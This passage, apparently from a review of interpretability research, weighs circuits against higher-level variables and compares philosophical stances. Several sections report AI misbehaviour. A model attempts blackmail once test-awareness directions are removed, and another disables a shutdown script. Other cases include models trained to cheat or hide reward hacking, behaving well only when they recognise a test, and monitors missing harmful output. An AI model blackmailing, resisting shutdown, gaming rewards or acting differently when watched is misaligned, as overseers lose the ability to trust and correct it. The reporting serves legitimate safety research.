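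Gurnee and colleagues compare this organisation to global workspace theory, on which information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that many specialised brain processes can read. They report three structural similarities in the model:

- The J-space carries meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that, the readings are mostly noise, and afterwards they mainly reflect the next word.
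- It has limited capacity. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.
- Later components amplify it. In the middle layers, MLP blocks respond about ten times as strongly to these directions as to random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies their content between positions.

Switching off the top 1% of those heads cut how often the model could report a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. This finding about circuits supports a claim about higher-level variables, because the heads help explain how a single variable reaches so many parts of the model.

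Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's function with the brain's and take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also see several close similarities to the human workspace. But a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass, and the researchers found no clearly separate specialised modules.

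The workspace idea also suggested a way to train models. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on ethical answers. In later tests without the request to reflect, its average score for dishonesty about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

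### Finding concealed behaviour

Safety researchers particularly want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They call this recognition evaluation awareness. Gurnee and colleagues studied it in Sonnet 4.5 using a scenario where an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The J-space readings included "leverage" and "threat" before the model had written anything, but also "fake" and "fictional".

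The researchers then removed about 30 directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from the model's middle layers. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations toward or away from a chosen direction. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the change. With the directions removed, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

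A safety team that relied on the unmodified test would have seen no blackmail. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only part of why it had behaved well. The researchers picked the words from readings on these same six prompts, so the list might work less well on other scenarios.

They also examined models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly as it began to respond, but almost never in a normally trained version. Another had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even on unrelated prompts, and never appeared in the comparison model's readings. The researchers already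 knew what each model had learned, so these results don't show how often the lens would reveal an unknown fault.

The sparse bracket circuit, by contrast, revealed minor faults that nobody had planted in a very small model. The lens has been tried on far more serious behaviour, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might miss well-practised misbehaviour, which may bypass the J-space, and might not clearly show a plan that no single token names.

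### How much of a model each description covers

Neither approach covers most of what a language model does. The sparse circuits cover narrow tasks with two possible answers. The attribution graphs cover more varied behaviour but often fail to give a clear account. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for the planned rhyme before the second line began in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the replacement network had no feature for the planned word.

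Higher-level variables have a different gap, which is that changing one can alter some behaviors that depend on a fact but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Spanish passages to Sonnet 4.5 and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When the model was asked which language the passage was in, its answer changed to French. When it was asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

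A single variable for "the passage is in Spanish" therefore doesn't explain everything the model does with Spanish text. The J-space value determines the model's stated answer, but something outside that value keeps the continuation in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, even those where changing it had no effect, so a lens reading, like a probe's, doesn't establish that the model uses the value for the task.

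Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position did the most damage to reasoning that combines unspoken concepts, and much less to routine prediction. When the removal covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Translation and summarising also became much worse. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and most next-word predictions on ordinary text were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems suffered less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

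### Which results can be compared

Several of these studies make fair comparisons, but none of those comparisons is between a circuit and a higher-level variable. Gao and colleagues compared circuits in sparse and dense models on the same tasks, after matching how well the models predicted code. Huang and colleagues compared causal variables with other predictors, testing all their methods on the same model and inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared directions inside and outside the J-space within the same representation.

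Comparing results across the studies is much riskier. Both Anthropic studies examined questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but the 70% success rate of the J-space swaps isn't directly comparable to the quarter of prompts for which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. The 70% comes from newer models and from prompts chosen because the intermediate step was known. It measures whether one intervention changed the answer, while the quarter reflects the researchers' judgement of whether they had learned something about how the model reached its answer. A swap can succeed without revealing which components computed "spider" or how later layers turned it into "8".

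Prediction has a similar problem. Researchers learned from the bracket circuit what kind of input would cause an error and why. Huang and colleagues' method estimates whether a particular answer is right, but doesn't identify which kinds of input will cause errors.

The indirect object task would allow a direct test, because researchers have already mapped a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small and know which higher-level variable to look for. They could finalize both explanations using ordinary English prompts, then change the templates or the language of the names. For each new prompt, they would make one prediction by running the circuit alone and another by counterfactual simulation with the variable. Comparing how well the two predict the full model's mistakes would show whether the circuit's extra detail helps or ties the explanation too closely to the original prompts.

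## What realists, reductionists and pragmatists recommend to researchers

Suppose a team trains thirty copies of a chat model from different random starting weights. All thirty refuse harmful requests, and the team finds a circuit in each that reproduces the refusals, but the circuits use different attention heads in different layers. The team has to decide what to study next and what would count as success. Few realists, reductionists or pragmatists have discussed this exact case, but their views imply quite different answers.

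### Finding how the parts are organised

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by working out how its parts are organised. Researchers first break a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), then find which part of the network performs each one (localisation), and finally try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

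Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families such as line detectors, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. To check that the curve detectors weren't just responding to particular curved objects, they tested these neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its design, in which simple filters combine into lines and lines into curves.

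Under this approach, the team would divide refusal in the thirty chat models into steps, perhaps recognising harm and then starting a refusal, and locate each step in each model. It would succeed if it could use the shared design to build a network that refused the same requests as the originals. Kästner and Crook don't ask for an explanation of every weight. They expect findings to transfer between models, partly because Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should end up with similar functional organisation. The thirty models would be a good test of that expectation.

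Kästner and Crook accept that this work is demanding and may be worthwhile only where failures are dangerous. They illustrate what it can reveal with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, but researchers could easily explain the mistake once they found neurons that respond to both images and text.

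Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes mechanisms as nested, so that each part of a mechanism can be a mechanism with its own parts. How far down researchers go depends on their practical interests. On this view, the thirty models could share one mechanism at the level of steps and have thirty different ones at the level of heads. Strict mechanists object that a complete explanation must include every causally relevant part, down to the hardware. Rabiza replies that a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some of the structure, is often enough. Hardware details rarely affect whether a network's decision is right, although a slow processor could matter in a self-driving car.

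Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They hold that trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. If one chat model recognises harm in layer 8 and another in layer 12, an explanation that names the layer can be faithful to only one of them, while one that gives only the order of the steps could be faithful to both.

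They also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny XOR network, unless most of those fail some further test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge assuming that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. They offer this as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and say researchers should consider changing direction if it proves false. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented concepts to describe unfamiliar systems.

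### Looking for what the thirty models share

A realist about patterns would start with what the circuits have in common. Dennett's criterion suggests looking for a description of all thirty models that is shorter than thirty circuit diagrams, and List and Menzies's account suggests looking for a variable that makes the difference to whether a model refuses, regardless of which circuit implements it. An obvious candidate is "the model has classified the request as harmful".

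The team could develop this hypothesis on twenty of the models and test it on the other ten. In each of those ten, it would find the variable using some requests, then swap the variable's value between new requests. The test would succeed if the same rule predicted the answers in all ten models and the variable represented a step before the decision to refuse.

This overlaps with the mechanists' approach. Kästner and Crook describe the components they look for as patterns in Dennett's sense, and a step in one of Rabiza's higher-level mechanisms can be a higher-level variable. The main difference is that a realist about patterns could consider the work finished without knowing which attention heads compute the variable, whereas Kästner and Crook would still want to know how the parts produce it.

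### Explaining each circuit separately

For a reductionist who follows Kim, "the refusal mechanism" is shorthand for a list of thirty mechanisms. The team should therefore finish explaining each circuit, and it succeeds when it can predict how removing any head will affect any of the models. This advice is sensible if a company plans to deploy only one of the thirty models, but less useful if it is about to train a thirty-first, since thirty separate explanations don't imply what the next circuit will look like. The reductionist could sort the circuits into types and estimate how common each type is, but that gives only probabilities for the new model.

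Critics sometimes call mechanistic interpretability reductionist. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge because mechanisms exist at many levels and a mechanist need not treat the lower ones as more real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even use neural networks to illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism, since researchers know every part of a network exactly and still do not understand it. A reductionist could fairly answer that this shows a limit of human understanding, and that the parts may still fully explain the network.

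### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a "proxy task", a task on today's models whose measurable result shows whether the research is making progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

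One reason was the team's disappointment with the results of reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. Self-repair made it hard to get clear results from interventions. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into features, always left part of the activations unexplained. Training larger ones revealed concepts that the smaller ones had missed.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately, but learned more from testing them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

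The other reason was that newer models behave in ways more relevant to safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour, but doubts this.

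A pragmatist would first ask why the team wants to understand refusal. If it wants the models to refuse more reliably, it should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering the activations or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Nanda's team did this to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The written reasoning suggested that the model was trying to follow conflicting instructions to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to find a circuit.

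Pragmatists can still aim for understanding, because Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task. For example, if refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should stop a model from refusing. Google DeepMind's researchers also think that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that most of the field's successes have come from the clear structure. They are willing to leave the rest unexplained, so a shared variable that accounted for most refusals would probably satisfy them, even if each of the thirty models had its own exceptions.

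The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for the field probably dead. Google DeepMind does not ask everyone to stop reverse engineering, which it calls one bet among several, but it argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models with small circuits, gave a personal defence of the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print occasional messages. Each test reveals a little, but the overall picture can mislead. Looking inside the model is like switching to a real debugger, which often shows programmers that they were making several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside would matter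 most for questions that are hard to settle from behaviour, such as whether a model is hiding its goals.

His other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better idea of which changes might break it.

Gao would probably advise the team to choose a model small enough to explain completely and keep making the tests harder. One such test replaces a feature's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers have devised, so progress means passing gradually stricter ones. Gao notes that the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and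 left the MLP blocks unexplained. Sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that full understanding may be impossible.

One commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean. Nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind, and even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. The commenter couldn't see how Gao's goal differs from the pragmatic one if he only wants explanations more reliable than those from simpler methods.

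The two camps disagree about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind thinks researchers should have to show that reverse engineering helps with practical tasks. Gao would also count a more complete explanation of a small model as progress, even if it has no immediate use. Gao's standard makes sense if researchers learn from such an explanation how to explain the next model, but the benefit may take years to appear.

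Other critics think the pragmatic approach aims too low. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what comparable result pragmatic work could achieve. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that research can improve a safety score without explaining how a model works, or explain how it works without improving the score. If both kinds of work have to beat simple methods on the same tasks, research aimed at understanding will tend to disappear. Google DeepMind accepts predictions as proxy tasks, which partly answers this concern, although a team under pressure may still prefer tasks with obvious practical value.

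*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting, as an alternative to both approaches. In one example, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. The team could train an assistant to predict the effects of interventions on all thirty chat models. People would then understand refusal only if they could learn enough from the lists. yogesh raises a similar concern about having a language model describe activations in ordinary prose, because it may describe things that the activations don't contain.

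### Whether multiple realisation limits both levels

Some AI safety researchers are more pessimistic. From cases like the thirty circuits, they conclude that multiple realisation limits any attempt to predict a model's behaviour by breaking it into causal parts. Part of their evidence is self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. They also cite experiments in which models produced harmful output while monitors reading the models' activations detected nothing wrong. They expect the problem to grow as larger networks acquire more ways to do the same thing.

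Self-repair mainly counts against explanations that name a single component as the cause. If another head supplies the same information after the first is removed, a circuit diagram without that backup head is incomplete, but the higher-level explanation still holds and may explain why the answer didn't change. Circuit researchers can add the backup heads to the diagram, as Kevin Wang and colleagues did in their 2022 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Some apparent self-repair is only rescaling, with no other component taking over.

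The evidence about monitors is a problem for both levels. Anyone who uses a higher-level variable relies on an alignment map. If harmful behaviour can occur with activations that the map translates as "harmless", the map is wrong, however well it worked on ordinary requests. The variable may still be real, because the later layers may respond to something that all the harmful cases share and the monitor missed. If so, interventions on those layers should reveal it and allow researchers to build a better map. If the cases share nothing except the harmful output, there is no higher-level variable to find, and researchers can only list the many realisers.

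The argument is strongest against guarantees that an explanation covers every case. Finding thirty realisers of refusal doesn't rule out a thirty-first, and testing an alignment map on a million prompts doesn't show that it works on all others. The argument is weaker against causal explanation in general, because higher-level variables can also be causes. Putnam and Fodor took multiple realisation as a reason to look for such variables.

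### Pluralism and a missing middle level

Williams and colleagues would reject the idea that the team must find one correct level. They criticise the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they take from Sharkey and colleagues, because it assumes that every network has one natural division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which are the true mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by describing how ion channels open and close. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

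They also recommend studying behaviour alongside the internals. The team could first find unusual requests on which each model's refusals break down. Models that fail on the same requests may be using the same algorithm, so the team would know which circuits to compare first. This would take much less work than analysing all thirty, although models can also fail alike because they learned from the same data.

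Pluralists and realists disagree less about how to do research than about what the results mean. A realist takes successful predictions and interventions as evidence that a variable is real, while Williams and colleagues take them as the reason to use it. Both would discard a variable that failed those tests. The disagreement could affect research if two descriptions passed, since someone who expects only one correct way to divide a model into variables would keep looking for a way to eliminate one of them.

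Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, thinks the usual accounts of language models all miss Marr's algorithmic level. People who call these models pattern-matching engines describe the objective that shaped them, but not what training produced. Kelly compares this to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of its drainage system. Researchers who study circuits explain particular behaviours without showing how they add up to a whole. Those who describe models in terms of reasoning or understanding cover the whole system, but don't ground their description in mechanisms.

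Kelly proposes describing language models as systems of "representational compression". Training preserves statistical patterns that recur across many texts, but not the links between a particular claim and its evidence. A model can therefore produce text that looks like a reference to evidence even though no evidence led it to the claim.

Kelly is right that thirty circuit diagrams would not be a theory of language models. But an algorithm that predicts the results of interventions in all thirty models would be an account at Marr's algorithmic level, even though it covers only one behaviour. Researchers have already tested such accounts for comparing objects and adding numbers. Representational compression is much broader, but it doesn't predict what any of the thirty models would do if the team changed an intermediate variable. It may be more useful for deciding how far to trust a model's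 claims than for choosing the team's next experiment.

### Which disagreements change the experiments

Suppose the team swaps the value of "the request is harmful" in all 30 models, and 24 of them respond as predicted. A realist would say that these 24 share a mechanism, while a reductionist would say they have 24 mechanisms with a similar effect. Both expect the swap to keep working in those models, and removing a particular attention head to have different effects in different models. No further experiment on the 24 would decide between them, so for the team the disagreement is only about wording. The realist and the reductionist would also want to know what the other six models are doing, though the pragmatist might not.

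Researchers disagree about what to do next. A realist about patterns would train a thirty-first model and look for the same variable. A reductionist would keep removing heads from the models the team already has. Gao would try to explain what remains unexplained in one small model. A pragmatist who had found an easy way to make all thirty refuse reliably might move on to another problem.

Each of them could also be wrong. If the thirty-first model refuses in an entirely different way, the shared pattern is less general than the realist thought, but the reductionist's explanations of the first thirty still hold. If the pragmatist's fix works on the test requests but fails after further training, the team will wish it had understood why the fix worked. The team could test how well each explanation lasts by writing down its predictions, training all thirty models a little further, and checking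 which predictions still hold. That would also test Gao's claim that understanding lasts longer than a fix found by trial and error.
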